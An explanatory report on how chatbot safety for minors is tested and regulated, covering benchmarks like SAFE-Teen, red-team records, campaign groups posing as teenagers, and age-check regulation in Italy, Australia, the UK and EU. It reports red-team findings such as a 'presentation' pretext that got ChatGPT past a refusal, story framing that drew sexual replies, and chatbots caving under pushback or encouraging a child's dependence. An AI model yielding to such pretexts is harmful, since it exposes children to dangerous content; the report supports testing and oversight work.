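Researchers outside the companies have built their own benchmarks, standard sets of test items that anyone can use to compare models. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tests whether models refuse unsuitable requests from children. The researchers studied how pupils at a middle school used and sometimes misused a chatbot, then wrote 299 test items by hand rather than taking them from the pupils' conversations. They tested six models, and the results varied substantially between models and system prompts.

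SproutBench, another 2025 benchmark, has 1,283 items for ages 0 to 18 and covers emotional dependency and privacy as well as harmful content. *CAREBench*, a 2026 benchmark, points out that no clinicians or child-safety specialists annotated SproutBench. According to Mock and colleagues, neither SproutBench nor MinorBench scores a full conversation. KORA, a 2026 benchmark with 781 items for ages 7 to 17, scores full conversations.

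The SAFE-Teen study is the most useful of these for judging how a chatbot treats a teenager over a longer conversation. Twelve clinicians helped design it and wrote scenarios for it, some based on real cases. A language model played a teenager aged 13 to 17. At chosen points, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. For example, when the chatbot suggested telling a parent, the teenager agreed in one copy and declined in the other. Because the copies were identical up to that point, the researchers could see how much the teenager's reply affected the chatbot's behaviour.

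One study tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations. About half of the conversations included a system prompt that identified the user as a teenager and told the chatbot how to behave. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria without that prompt and 24.9% with it. The scoring was somewhat strict, because a chatbot failed a criterion for a scenario if it failed that criterion in any version of the scenario. Failure rates without the prompt ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

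The prompt worked much better for some harms than others. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, although many of the replies that no longer failed only partly met the criterion. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A chatbot can follow an instruction not to encourage dependence fairly easily, but it has to recognise a hint about suicide before it can follow its instructions on how to respond.

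The chatbot often gave in when teenagers pushed back. A test in which the teenager accepts the first answer would miss these failures. When teenagers pushed back after the chatbot had set a limit, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and still rose by 9.9 points with it. When they declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 points with it.

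Some chatbots also saved the reasoning they produced before replying. An automated reviewer found that 58% of replies failed when this reasoning mentioned a risk but did not include a plan for every step the criterion required, compared with 14% when it did. Testing whether a model can recognize that a teenager is suicidal is therefore a poor substitute for reading its replies.

None of these benchmarks appears to use minors' own conversations as test items, for which privacy is a good reason. None of the research compares a chatbot's score with its behaviour in long chats with real teenagers, so the best evidence on whether short tests predict longer behaviour comes from simulations, and it is discouraging. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) found that models' scores changed between its single-message and conversation tests. Even the model that did best in conversation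 scored negatively in six of the ten conversations that involved relational pressure.

Providers can close the gap more easily than academics because they have the conversation records. OpenAI already bases its under-18 tests on real use, but outsiders cannot inspect the examples to check how representative they are.

### What a red-team record should contain

A regulator can learn very little from a bare statement that red-teaming took place, such as the one Chai gave eSafety. The testers might have spent an afternoon asking for explicit stories, or a month posing as lonely 14-year-olds. A useful record would have entries like these, for an imaginary companion provider:

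| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Sexual role-play with users registered as 13 to 15, in English text |
| System version | The model, system prompt and filters in service on 2 March |
| Testers | Two contractors and a child-safety specialist, 60 hours in total |
| Findings | 18 sexual replies in 400 attempts, 15 of them after the tester proposed writing a story |
| Fix | Reply classifier retrained on story-based examples by 9 March |
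| Retest | 2 sexual replies in the same 400 attempts; 5 in 200 new attempts |

The system version matters because a provider may change its model or filters the week after the test. The scope shows what the testers left out, in this case voice, images, self-harm and every language except English. The testers' hours and expertise help to show whether they found few problems because the chatbot is safe or because they didn't search thoroughly.

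The retest is the most informative entry. The failure rate on the old attempts fell from 4.5% to 0.5%. On the new attempts it was 2.5%, and with numbers this small, the difference from 4.5% could be chance. The provider may have taught its classifier to recognise the testers' particular stories without doing much about stories in general. Readers would miss this possibility if the record gave only the results for the old attempts.

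Published system cards contain parts of such a record. Anthropic's reviewers found that the new Claude model sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way of coping. Before launch, the company added language to Claude.ai's system prompt to discourage this, and reported that the change only partly solved the problem. Admitting this makes the account more believable, but Anthropic gives no figures for the behaviour before and after the change.

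OpenAI tests new models with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that worked in earlier rounds of testing. In one set of tests, half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so the model could not pass that half simply because it had been trained on the same prompts. Those prompts concerned biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. A provider could use the same method to test for sexual role-play with teenagers, or any other harm, if it can keep some of its test prompts out of training.

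### Has a regulator accepted a test score?

No regulator appears to have publicly accepted a test score as sufficient proof that a chatbot protects minors. The ICO cleared Snap without citing any tests of My AI's replies, eSafety declined to comment on whether the companies' tools worked, and the FTC has not yet commented on the results it demanded. Regulators have not publicly called a good score inadequate in these cases either, so providers cannot clearly tell what score would be good enough.

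Some of this caution is justified. A provider normally writes the test, chooses the examples, sets the standard and decides which results to publish. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should not generally compare scores from different system cards. If a regulator accepts a score of 0.95 this year, the same score could mean something different next year.

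A regulator could require in advance that providers test whole conversations on the version of the chatbot that teenagers receive, using a stated number of independent scenarios. It could keep some of those scenarios secret from the provider. The tests would also have to be much larger than the published ones seem to be. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot fails a teenager in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, a provider would need about 30,000 independent conversations with no failures. Anthropic's child safety test appears to have had the statistical weight of about 140 independent conversations.

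## Tests of the live service by regulators and outsiders

An adult can check some safety claims by opening an account as a 14-year-old, talking to the chatbot and keeping the transcript. This tests the service a teenager would get that day, including the sign-up page, the filters and the system prompt. Providers' published tests often leave some of these out.

Regulators have seldom published tests of live chatbots. eSafety did not run any on the four companion services, and the ICO's decision on My AI does not describe any. Italy's Garante did inspect Replika's sign-up process, but campaign groups and journalists have produced most of the evidence about what chatbots write to children.

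### Replika's age gate

On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka, the US company behind Replika, to stop using Italian users' data immediately. Press reports and tests of the app had found replies unsuitable for children. The Garante also objected that nothing kept children out. Replika asked new users only for their name, email address and gender, and did not block people who said they were underage.

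This kind of evidence takes little effort to collect and is hard to dispute. One successful registration by a self-declared 12-year-old would disprove Luka's claim that it excluded minors, regardless of any statistics about the average user.

In June 2023 the Garante suspended the order on conditions. Luka had to:

- put an age gate on every registration page
- add a cooling-off period, so that a child it had turned away could not immediately enter a different date of birth
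- show Italian users an updated privacy notice before they registered
- give people a simple way to exercise their rights over their data
- let users flag inappropriate replies
- submit a plan for keeping minors out, possibly by analysing the language they used.

An official could confirm most of these by opening the website. None set a target for how many children the gate had to stop.

In later technical checks, the Garante also looked for ways round the gate. It found that a user could avoid the cooling-off period by switching to private browsing. In that mode a browser starts without the stored files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, so a child could try again at once with an earlier year of birth. Users could also change their date of birth after registering, and Luka did not verify the change, so a 13-year-old who had lied to get in could later enter their real age and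 carry on chatting.

In May 2025 the Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka. It found that Luka had no age checks when the Garante first intervened, had not identified a valid legal ground for using people's data, and had given users an inadequate privacy policy. It also ordered Luka to comply with the law and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

An age gate helped end the emergency restriction on Replika, but the age checks failed when someone made a determined attempt to get past them. The Garante could have spent an afternoon in 2023 testing whether private browsing bypassed the checks, before it suspended the order. Its inspection also dealt with who could access the service, and the fine did not depend on how often Replika sent sexual messages to children who got in.

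### ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy

The Garante imposed a similar order on OpenAI on 30 March 2023. The regulator said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal ground for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check ages, although its terms required users to be at least 13. Ten days earlier, a fault had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI responded to the order by closing ChatGPT to users in Italy.

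On 11 April the Garante told OpenAI to make some changes by 30 April, including a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age question when the service reopened. OpenAI had until 31 May to submit a plan for an age verification system and until 30 September to put the system in place. The system had to exclude children under 13, and 13- to 17-year-olds without a parent's consent.

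ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Existing users had to click a button confirming that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. New users had to enter a date of birth, and OpenAI turned away those under 13. OpenAI also published more information about how it used data and offered a form for opting out of training.

A 12-year-old could pass this check by claiming to be 13. The Garante evidently knew the check was weak, since it had already set a September deadline for a stronger one. It accepted visible changes and that deadline as enough to end the emergency, and postponed the harder question of whether the age checks worked.

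The Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. It cited the lack of a legal ground for training, poor information for users, OpenAI's failure to notify it of the March 2023 data breach, and the lack of age verification. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI said the fine was disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period in question, and appealed. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

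After the annulment, other regulators can't safely cite the 2024 decision as a ruling on what age checks a chatbot needs. The 2023 order still led to an age question and an opt-out form for Italians within a month.

### Adults posing as teenagers

Campaign groups have tested what happens after a child gains access to a chatbot. ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, two US online child-safety groups, tested Character.AI for *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested ChatGPT for *Fake Friend* (2025) and later published further tests. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for families, has assessed many chatbots, often with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab.

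| Test | Accounts | Prompts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, April 2025 | Invented teenagers on Character.AI, Replika and Nomi | Conversations about sex, self-harm and other risks | All three unacceptable for under-18s |
| CCDH, August 2025 | Three invented 13-year-olds on ChatGPT | 60 prompts, each also sent 20 times through the API | 53% of 1,200 API replies harmful |
| ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, September 2025 | Invented 13- to 17-year-olds on Character.AI | 50 hours of conversation with 50 characters | 669 harmful interactions |
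| CCDH, October 2025 | None; API only | 120 prompts each to GPT-5 and GPT-4o | Harmful replies: 53% for GPT-5, 43% for GPT-4o |
| Common Sense Media, January 2026 | Invented teenagers on Grok | Tests of the app, the website and Grok on X | Weak age checks and an ineffective Kids Mode |
| CCDH and CNN, March 2026 | Invented teenagers on ten chatbots | Scenarios about planning violent attacks | Eight of the ten usually gave help |

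The Character.AI testers recorded a harmful interaction about every four and a half minutes. They classified 296 interactions as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation or addiction, 98 as violence or self-harm, 58 as mental health risks, and 44 as racism or hate speech. In one conversation, a character based on Rey from *Star Wars* told a 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking her prescribed antidepressants.

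The headline figures leave out the total number of replies, so the count of 669 cannot be converted into a failure rate. If the testers received one reply a minute, they read about 3,000, and 669 would be 22% of them. At two replies a minute, the rate would be 11%. Classifying the replies also required judgement, especially for emotional manipulation. Most people would object to a character that begs a child not to leave, but they might disagree about one that tells the child it missed them.

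For CCDH's August test, researchers invented three 13-year-olds, one each for self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and drugs and alcohol. ChatGPT sometimes refused a request and then answered it after the researcher said the information was for a presentation. A child could easily think of that excuse, so the finding is worrying even if nobody knows how many children try it.

The 53% figure comes from the API test, in which CCDH sent the prompts directly to the underlying model, bypassing any safeguards that OpenAI had added to the ChatGPT app for teenagers or other users. The 1,200 replies came from only 60 prompts, each sent 20 times. The prompts weren't a random sample of teenagers' questions. If they had been, the margin of error would be about 3 points if all the replies were independent, and about 13 points if replies to the same prompt tended to agree.

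In CCDH's October comparison, GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies and GPT-4o gave 52. That gap could be due to chance, depending on how many prompts the two models handled differently. GPT-5 also invited the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its replies, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The percentage alone does not show whether this change was bad, because a follow-up offer to a teenager asking about self-harm could lead towards help or towards more harmful detail.

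Common Sense Media relies more on expert judgement than on counts. In November 2025, working with the Brainstorm lab, it judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The chatbots often responded well to a single explicit message about suicide but missed warning signs that a simulated teenager scattered through a longer conversation. SAFE-Teen, the academic benchmark that simulated thousands of conversations, found a similar weakness with indirect hints. Because the two projects used different methods, this shared finding is more convincing than either group's headline score.

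### How legislators and regulators used the tests

Common Sense Media took its results to legislators. Robbie Torney, who worked on its AI assessments, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025, at a hearing where parents also described harm to their children. The organisation sponsored a California bill, AB 1064, to stop companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, saying it was so broad that it might effectively ban minors from using these tools.

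California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder law, SB 243. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is an AI. An operator can comply with the reminder rule even if its chatbot fails most of the campaigners' tests.

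A group that tests chatbots and also sponsors legislation has a reason to publicise the worst replies, just as a provider has a reason to publicise its best scores. Full transcripts reduce this problem because readers can judge the replies for themselves, but readers also need to see the conversations that went well to judge how hard the testers had to work to get the bad replies.

Regulators have relied on outsiders' tests less openly. The closest example involving a chatbot is the Garante's 2023 order against Replika, which drew partly on press reports. The complaint against NGL also drew on media tests, though NGL's app was not a chatbot. No regulator appears to have published a decision against a chatbot provider based mainly on conversations in which a campaign group's testers posed as children.

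The tests may have influenced companies more directly. When Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, it mentioned recent news reports and questions from regulators. It was also facing lawsuits from families, so there is no way to tell how much the 669 interactions contributed.

### The objection that testers choose the worst prompts

Providers complain that these test conversations are unrepresentative. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors, Meta called the tests "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". It said sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' replies to under-18s over 30 days. OpenAI objected that CCDH's October test used the API and did not cover recent improvements to ChatGPT.

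OpenAI's objection is valid for tests of the API, which cannot show that a safeguard in the app failed. But it does not apply to CCDH's conversations through ChatGPT itself, or to the accounts on Character.AI.

Meta's figure and the newspaper's findings can both be right. Suppose one teenage conversation in 100 resembles the testers', half of those become sexual, and none of the others do. Only 0.5% of all conversations would be sexual, and the share of individual replies would be lower still. But a teenager who tried what the testers tried would have a 50% chance of getting sexual role-play. A provider that reports only the average hides the risk to the children most likely to encounter it.

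Meta's percentage also comes without the total number of replies. If its chatbots sent minors 10 million replies in those 30 days, 0.02% would be 2,000 sexual replies. The estimate presumably depends on a classifier too, so it would leave out any sexual replies the classifier missed.

Selected tests are best for checking absolute claims. If a provider says that its chatbot cannot have a sexual conversation with a 14-year-old, one genuine transcript refutes it. But 50 bad transcripts prove little against a claim that this happens in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, because the testers might have made 50 attempts or 5 million to get them. To check that claim, a regulator would need to know the number of attempts and have some idea of how closely they resembled ordinary use.

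CCDH used a method better suited to estimating frequency when it studied the images Grok posted on X. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images posted over 11 days, and identified 101 as sexualised images that appeared to show children. That rate implies roughly 23,000 such images in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, so the estimate does not support the claim in some accounts that there were "at least" 23,000. Meta's objection about manufactured prompts would not apply, because the sample came from images that users actually made.

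Researchers could sample Grok's images because they were public, but teenagers' conversations with companion chatbots are private, so outsiders usually have to pose as teenagers to test the chatbots. These tests would be more useful if testers fixed their prompts in advance, counted every attempt, and had two people classify each reply without knowing which chatbot wrote it. Testers could also run the same conversation from an account registered to a 25-year-old. If the two accounts receive similar replies, the provider's protections for teenagers probably have little effect.

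The law limits some tests. Providers' terms often forbid users to give a false age, so a researcher who gives one may lose the account or face a legal threat. Testing whether a chatbot will produce child abuse material is riskier, because the test may produce material that is illegal to possess. In November 2025 the UK government proposed allowing authorised organisations to run these tests.

### Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act

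In November 2026, eSafety Commissioner Inman Grant argued that company assurances are not enough and that regulators need to see more of the underlying systems, processes and outcomes of online services, according to Telecompaper.

If eSafety's testers posed as teenagers, they would get evidence only about outcomes. Suppose they received 12 sexual replies in 200 conversations. The transcripts would show that the safeguards failed, but not whether a classifier missed the messages, the provider had switched the classifier off, or the service treated the tester as an adult. To find out, eSafety would need the provider's logs and someone who could interpret them.

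Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care legislation on 25 November after the government made a deal with the Greens, according to So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026). The law strengthens the Commissioner's powers over online services and replaces the focus on particular kinds of content with a general duty. The September exposure draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), required providers to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", which meant weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of preventing it and the effect on privacy.

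The government changed the draft considerably before Parliament passed the bill. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) explains that the government dropped the minister's power to add new kinds of harmful material by regulation, and exempted some material connected with journalism, public health, entertainment and research. The draft is therefore a guide to how the government meant the system to work, but the Act sets a provider's exact duties.

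#### Fake identities and investigations

The bill contained provisions on "sock puppet identities", which usually means accounts in the name of an invented person, such as a researcher's fictional 14-year-old. A clear legal basis for these accounts would remove one of the main obstacles to testing chatbots while posing as a child.

The sock-puppet provisions seem aimed mainly at research. In the September draft, they follow the rules for giving researchers access to data. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) also deals with them under research and data access, and covers compliance and investigative powers separately. This matters for chatbot testing because if eSafety cannot use the resulting transcripts in court, it must repeat the tests under its investigative powers, and the provider may have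 changed the model by then.

The draft's clause on risk assessments required more than the Australian codes for chatbots do. A provider had to record how effective it expected each safeguard to be, the basis for that expectation, and how long the safeguard would remain effective. It had to repeat the assessment every year and before any change that could create new risks, whereas the existing code for messaging services can allow providers six months after the change to do so. It also had to keep the assessment for six years and give it to the Commissioner within 30 days of a request. The clause did not require an independent audit, which very large services in the EU must have.

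The requirement to state a basis would expose the weakness in Snap's risk table, where ratings fell from high to medium without any measurements. The Commissioner could also set benchmarks for providers' assessments, such as a set of long conversations with simulated teenagers, and require every companion provider to report how often its chatbot failed. The legislation Parliament passed requires annual written risk assessments (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*).

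The draft also let the Commissioner demand transparency reports on whether safeguards work and how a provider performs against set measures. Each report had to cover between 6 and 24 months, whereas eSafety asked about three months in its 2025 notices. A provider would gain less from a brief improvement if the report covered a longer period, but testing the live service would still be the quickest way to check a suspicious answer.

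#### Chatbots and emotional dependence

The legislation covers AI chatbot providers and gives them specific duties to protect under-18s, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. The draft's new category for AI services was narrower. It applied to services that let users generate material and share it on another online service, which would not obviously include private conversations with a companion chatbot. Other categories in the draft, such as designated internet services, might have covered those conversations.

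The amendment on emotional dependence, which the House of Representatives passed on 28 October, came from the independent MP Kate Chaney. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that it covers chatbot behaviour that both "simulates emotional intimacy" and encourages a child to rely on the chatbot instead of on other people. Bot Mutiny says both parts must apply. According to Telecompaper, the amendment does not stop children from using chatbots.

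This wording suits live testing fairly well because it concerns what the chatbot does. If a character tells an invented 14-year-old that her friends don't understand her and that she should stay and talk, the transcript is direct evidence of encouraging dependence. The tester does not have to show that a real child became dependent. A harder case is a chatbot that never criticises anyone's friends but is so attentive every night that a lonely teenager stops calling them. A short test would probably miss this, and even the result of a long test would depend on how the tester chose to behave.

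#### Penalties and start dates

Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* reports that the government proposed penalties of up to A$109.2 million when it introduced the bill. According to So, a later proposal would raise them to 5% of global revenue. That could be much more than the original maximum for a large company, but it might be very little for a seven-person companion service.

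The deal with the Greens also added a way for people to claim damages when platforms breach their duty (Taylor, 2026, *Digital duty of care laws*). The experts quoted in both articles discuss mainly social media companies, so it is less clear how the right would work for someone harmed by a companion chatbot. A family that sued would have transcripts from the child's account, which are much harder to dismiss as manufactured than a tester's.

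Under the September draft, the duty of care would begin just over a year after the bill receives royal assent. If that timetable holds, the duty cannot apply before late November 2027. The new system would also replace the existing industry codes and the Basic Online Safety Expectations, according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft. eSafety may therefore receive only one round of compliance reports under the companion chatbot code, in 2027, before the code is replaced.

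## Proof that age checks work

Many protections for minors work only if the provider knows which of its users are minors. Suppose a chatbot's teenage version gives harmful responses in 1% of conversations and its adult version does so in 10%. If the provider mistakes 5% of minors for adults, and all minors chat equally often, 1.45% of minors' conversations will be harmful. About a third of those will involve minors who were given the adult version.

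Regulators also ask about age first because adults may lawfully have conversations that a 14-year-old should not, so the rules often have to distinguish between users. A missing age check is easy to spot, as the Garante found with Replika. Many children are affected, since eight in ten in the UK now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator.

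### Four ways to check an age

The simplest method is self-declaration, in which users type a date of birth or tick a box. A child can pass by entering an earlier birth year. eSafety calls relying on this alone "flawed and inadequate", and the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 does not count it as age assurance.

The four companion providers that eSafety questioned in 2025 relied on users' self-declared ages, app store age ratings or both. The ratings added little, because Apple's age checks applied only when a parent had turned on parental controls. In eSafety's survey, 5% of children aged 10 to 17 had used a chatbot app meant for adults, which would be about 125,000 Australian children. Chai took no action when it found users below its minimum age, while the other three companies said they banned or suspended such users.

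Document checks are much harder to fool. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software compares it with a selfie. Some related methods use information that another organisation already holds, such as a bank's record of a customer's age. Ofcom accepts credit cards because UK issuers give them only to adults, but it rejects debit cards, which children can have. A paywall like Chai's would not count as an age check in the UK if it accepted debit cards.

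Facial age estimation software estimates a user's age from a selfie, without needing an identity document. A "liveness" check can help confirm that a real person is in front of the camera rather than a photograph of an adult. The method's weakness is that 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds look much the same.

A provider can also infer age from behaviour, such as when someone is online and what they write about. Most users never notice this check, and it can catch a child using a parent's account, which a single document check at sign-up would miss. But the provider has to analyse everyone's behaviour, including adults', and the clues can be misleading. For example, the check may mistake a teacher who asks about homework every evening for a child.

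Ofcom's published list of acceptable age-check methods does not include inferring age from how people use a service, though the list is not exhaustive. Young (2026) reported in *Ofcom investigates TikTok over 'serious doubts' its age checks work* that Ofcom opened an investigation in July 2026 that cast doubt on this method. The outcome could matter for chatbots because ChatGPT also infers age.

### What Ofcom and the European Commission ask for

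Services covered by the UK's strictest age rules need "highly effective" age assurance. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) sets four criteria:

| Criterion | What the provider must establish | Evidence Ofcom expects |
|---|---|---|
| Technical accuracy | The method judges age correctly in laboratory tests | Results on suitable measures, such as the rate of false negatives |
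| Robustness | It works in real conditions, including when children try to trick it | Tests in poor light and with bad cameras; defences against easy tricks |
| Reliability | It gives consistent results based on trustworthy evidence | Monitoring after launch; investigation of unexpected results |
| Fairness | It does not work much worse for some groups than others | Tests on diverse faces; comparison of errors by race and sex |

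Providers that estimate age must also use a "challenge age", as shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. If tests show a significant risk that the software will estimate a 17-year-old's age as 24, the provider can set the challenge age at 25 and send anyone who appears younger to a second check.

Providers should also avoid helping children get round the checks, for example by recommending a VPN, as Chub AI's message to Australian users did.

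The provider, its age-check supplier or an independent laboratory can run the tests. Certification helps to show compliance, but neither certification nor choosing a method from Ofcom's list guarantees it. Providers must keep records of the steps they take. A regulator could therefore receive a supplier's laboratory results that are weak evidence of how the check works in a particular app.

Yoti objects that children could easily fool some of the methods Ofcom lists, and it considers liveness detection essential, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti responds to Ofcom's guidance on age checks for porn sites*. Yoti sells age checks, so it has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but its objection is reasonable because a facial age estimate offers little protection if a child can pass it by holding up a photograph.

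The European Commission published its guidelines on protecting minors on 14 July 2025 (Wilson Sonsini, *European Commission Publishes DSA Guidelines on the Protection of Minors Online*). They are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to judge whether online platforms meet their duty to minors under the Digital Services Act (DSA). They cover chatbots built into a platform, but may not cover a companion app in which people talk only to the chatbot.

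5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) says that, under the guidelines, a platform should first assess whether an age check is proportionate, or whether something less intrusive would protect minors equally well. If the platform needs a check, the method must be accurate, reliable, robust, non-intrusive and non-discriminatory, according to VerifyMy's *EC releases guidelines on protection of children under DSA*. Self-declaration does not meet these criteria.

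The Commission prefers verification to estimation where access must be restricted to adults. VerifyMy's *EU child protection guidelines* explains that the Commission's draft excluded estimation, but the final text allows it as a supplement to verification or as a "temporary alternative" until suitable verification tools are available. Ofcom accepts facial estimation more readily, so the same selfie check could be a long-term solution in the UK and a temporary one in the EU.

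Neither regulator sets a numerical pass mark. Ofcom decided against one for now but may add thresholds as testing methods and standards improve, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online*. SCL's example of a threshold, 99% accuracy, would have the same flaw as the error rates eSafety asked for, because a service with few minors could reach it by treating everyone as an adult. A limit on the share of minors who pass as adults would be more useful, as long as everyone measured it the same way. Without such a limit, a provider that misses 5% of minors cannot tell from the guidance whether that is good enough.

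### Ofcom's cases and the limits of UK law

Ofcom opened its first investigation into a companion chatbot's age checks on 15 January 2026. It is examining whether Novi, the company behind Joi.com, failed to prevent children from accessing pornography and to keep a written assessment of whether children could use the service (Ofcom, *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance*, 2026). Novi had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK (SCL, *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*, 2026). The case was still open in June 2026.

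Ofcom's pornography cases show more clearly what it accepts. It fined AVS Group £1 million because it did not consider the company's existing age checks "highly effective". AVS then introduced checks that were "capable of being highly effective" on all 18 of its sites under investigation, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd's compliance*. That phrase echoes Ofcom's list of acceptable methods and describes the kind of check AVS adopted, not how many children it stopped.

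Another pornography company, Score Internet Group, missed its deadline but took steps to introduce effective checks after Ofcom intervened. Ofcom closed that case without a penalty, the National Law Review reports. Ofcom fined the company behind an AI "nudification" site £50,000 for having no effective age checks, taking into account the company's decision to withdraw from the UK.

Many chatbots fall outside these rules. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if it only lets people interact with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. The Act's specific duty for pornography publishers covers images, video and audio, so it may not apply to a companion chatbot that role-plays sex with a 14-year-old only in text. Ofcom could investigate X over Grok's sexualised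 images but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

The UK has started to close this gap with the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026 and lets the government bring more chatbots under the rules on illegal content. On 8 December the government began consulting on how to use the power, with responses due by 26 January 2027 and regulations to follow that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The proposals would require providers to reduce the risk of illegal material, but much of what worries parents, such as emotional dependence, is legal.

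*Growing up in the online world* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out a separate plan that relies directly on age checks. The government intends to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and to stop other chatbots from offering them sexual role-play. It promises "rigorous age checks", but if the regulations give Ofcom no numerical standard, Ofcom will face the same uncertainty over what counts as rigorous.

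Enforcement can also be difficult when a provider is abroad. AVS did not pay its penalties by the deadline. Griffiths (2026) explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a service solely for an unpaid fine if the service has since complied or withdrawn from the UK.

### How accurate the checks are

Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial evaluated more than 60 technologies for the government. Its final report, published in September 2025, concluded that age assurance can be private, efficient and effective, but that no single method suits every service. In June 2025 the broadcaster ABC reported that facial estimation in the trial had placed school students within 18 months of their true age in 85% of cases. That margin matters for services that need to separate teenagers from young adults, because overestimating a 17-year-old's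 age by a year or less is enough to classify them as an adult.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial age estimation software on photographs of people whose ages it knows. NIST published the first report of its current evaluation in May 2024. The average error on visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in its 2014 tests. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. NIST continues to test new software, so the best products have probably improved since then.

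It is hard to tell from an average error in years how many children would pass an age check. As a rough guide, suppose the software's estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with an average error of 3.1 years. The software would judge a person aged seventeen and a half to be over 18 about 45% of the time. With a challenge age of 25, where anyone judged to be younger than 25 gets a second check, the same person would avoid that check only about 3% of the time. But 78% of people who had just turned 22 would also be sent to it.

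OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. It uses signals such as the age the user gave, how long the account has existed and what times of day the person is active. If the system is unsure, it gives the user the under-18 version, which an adult can leave by proving their age, for example with a selfie. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. That figure may be out of date, but it shows that OpenAI can measure how often the system makes this error, so a regulator could reasonably ask for the latest figure.

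Character.AI combines its own age model with checks by an outside company, Persona. eSafety's account of the company's Australian checks gives no error rate. Anthropic, whose Claude app is only for adults, looks for users who say they are under 18. In December 2025 it said it was developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor.

### What a 5% error rate means for a million users

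Imagine a chatbot with 1,000,000 users, of whom 10% are minors. Its age check misses 5% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults:

| True age | Treated as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 140,000 | 860,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two error rates are equal, but the check misclassifies nine times as many adults as minors because there are nine times as many adults. Nearly a third of the people in the teenage version are adults. A provider with 45,000 annoyed customers will be tempted to relax the check, which would let more minors through. If the provider instead made the check strict enough to miss only 1% of minors, and it then wrongly flagged 20% of adults, it would misclassify 1,000 minors and 180,000 adults. A regulator needs both rates to see which choice the provider has made.

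Appeals can let more minors through. The 45,000 adults need a way to prove their age, and minors can use it too. If one in 20 of the 95,000 correctly identified minors got through with an older sibling's face, another 4,750 would reach the adult version. The total number of minors reaching it would almost double to 9,750, although the age model's miss rate would still be 5%. This is why Ofcom requires the whole process to be highly effective, including the steps after the first check.

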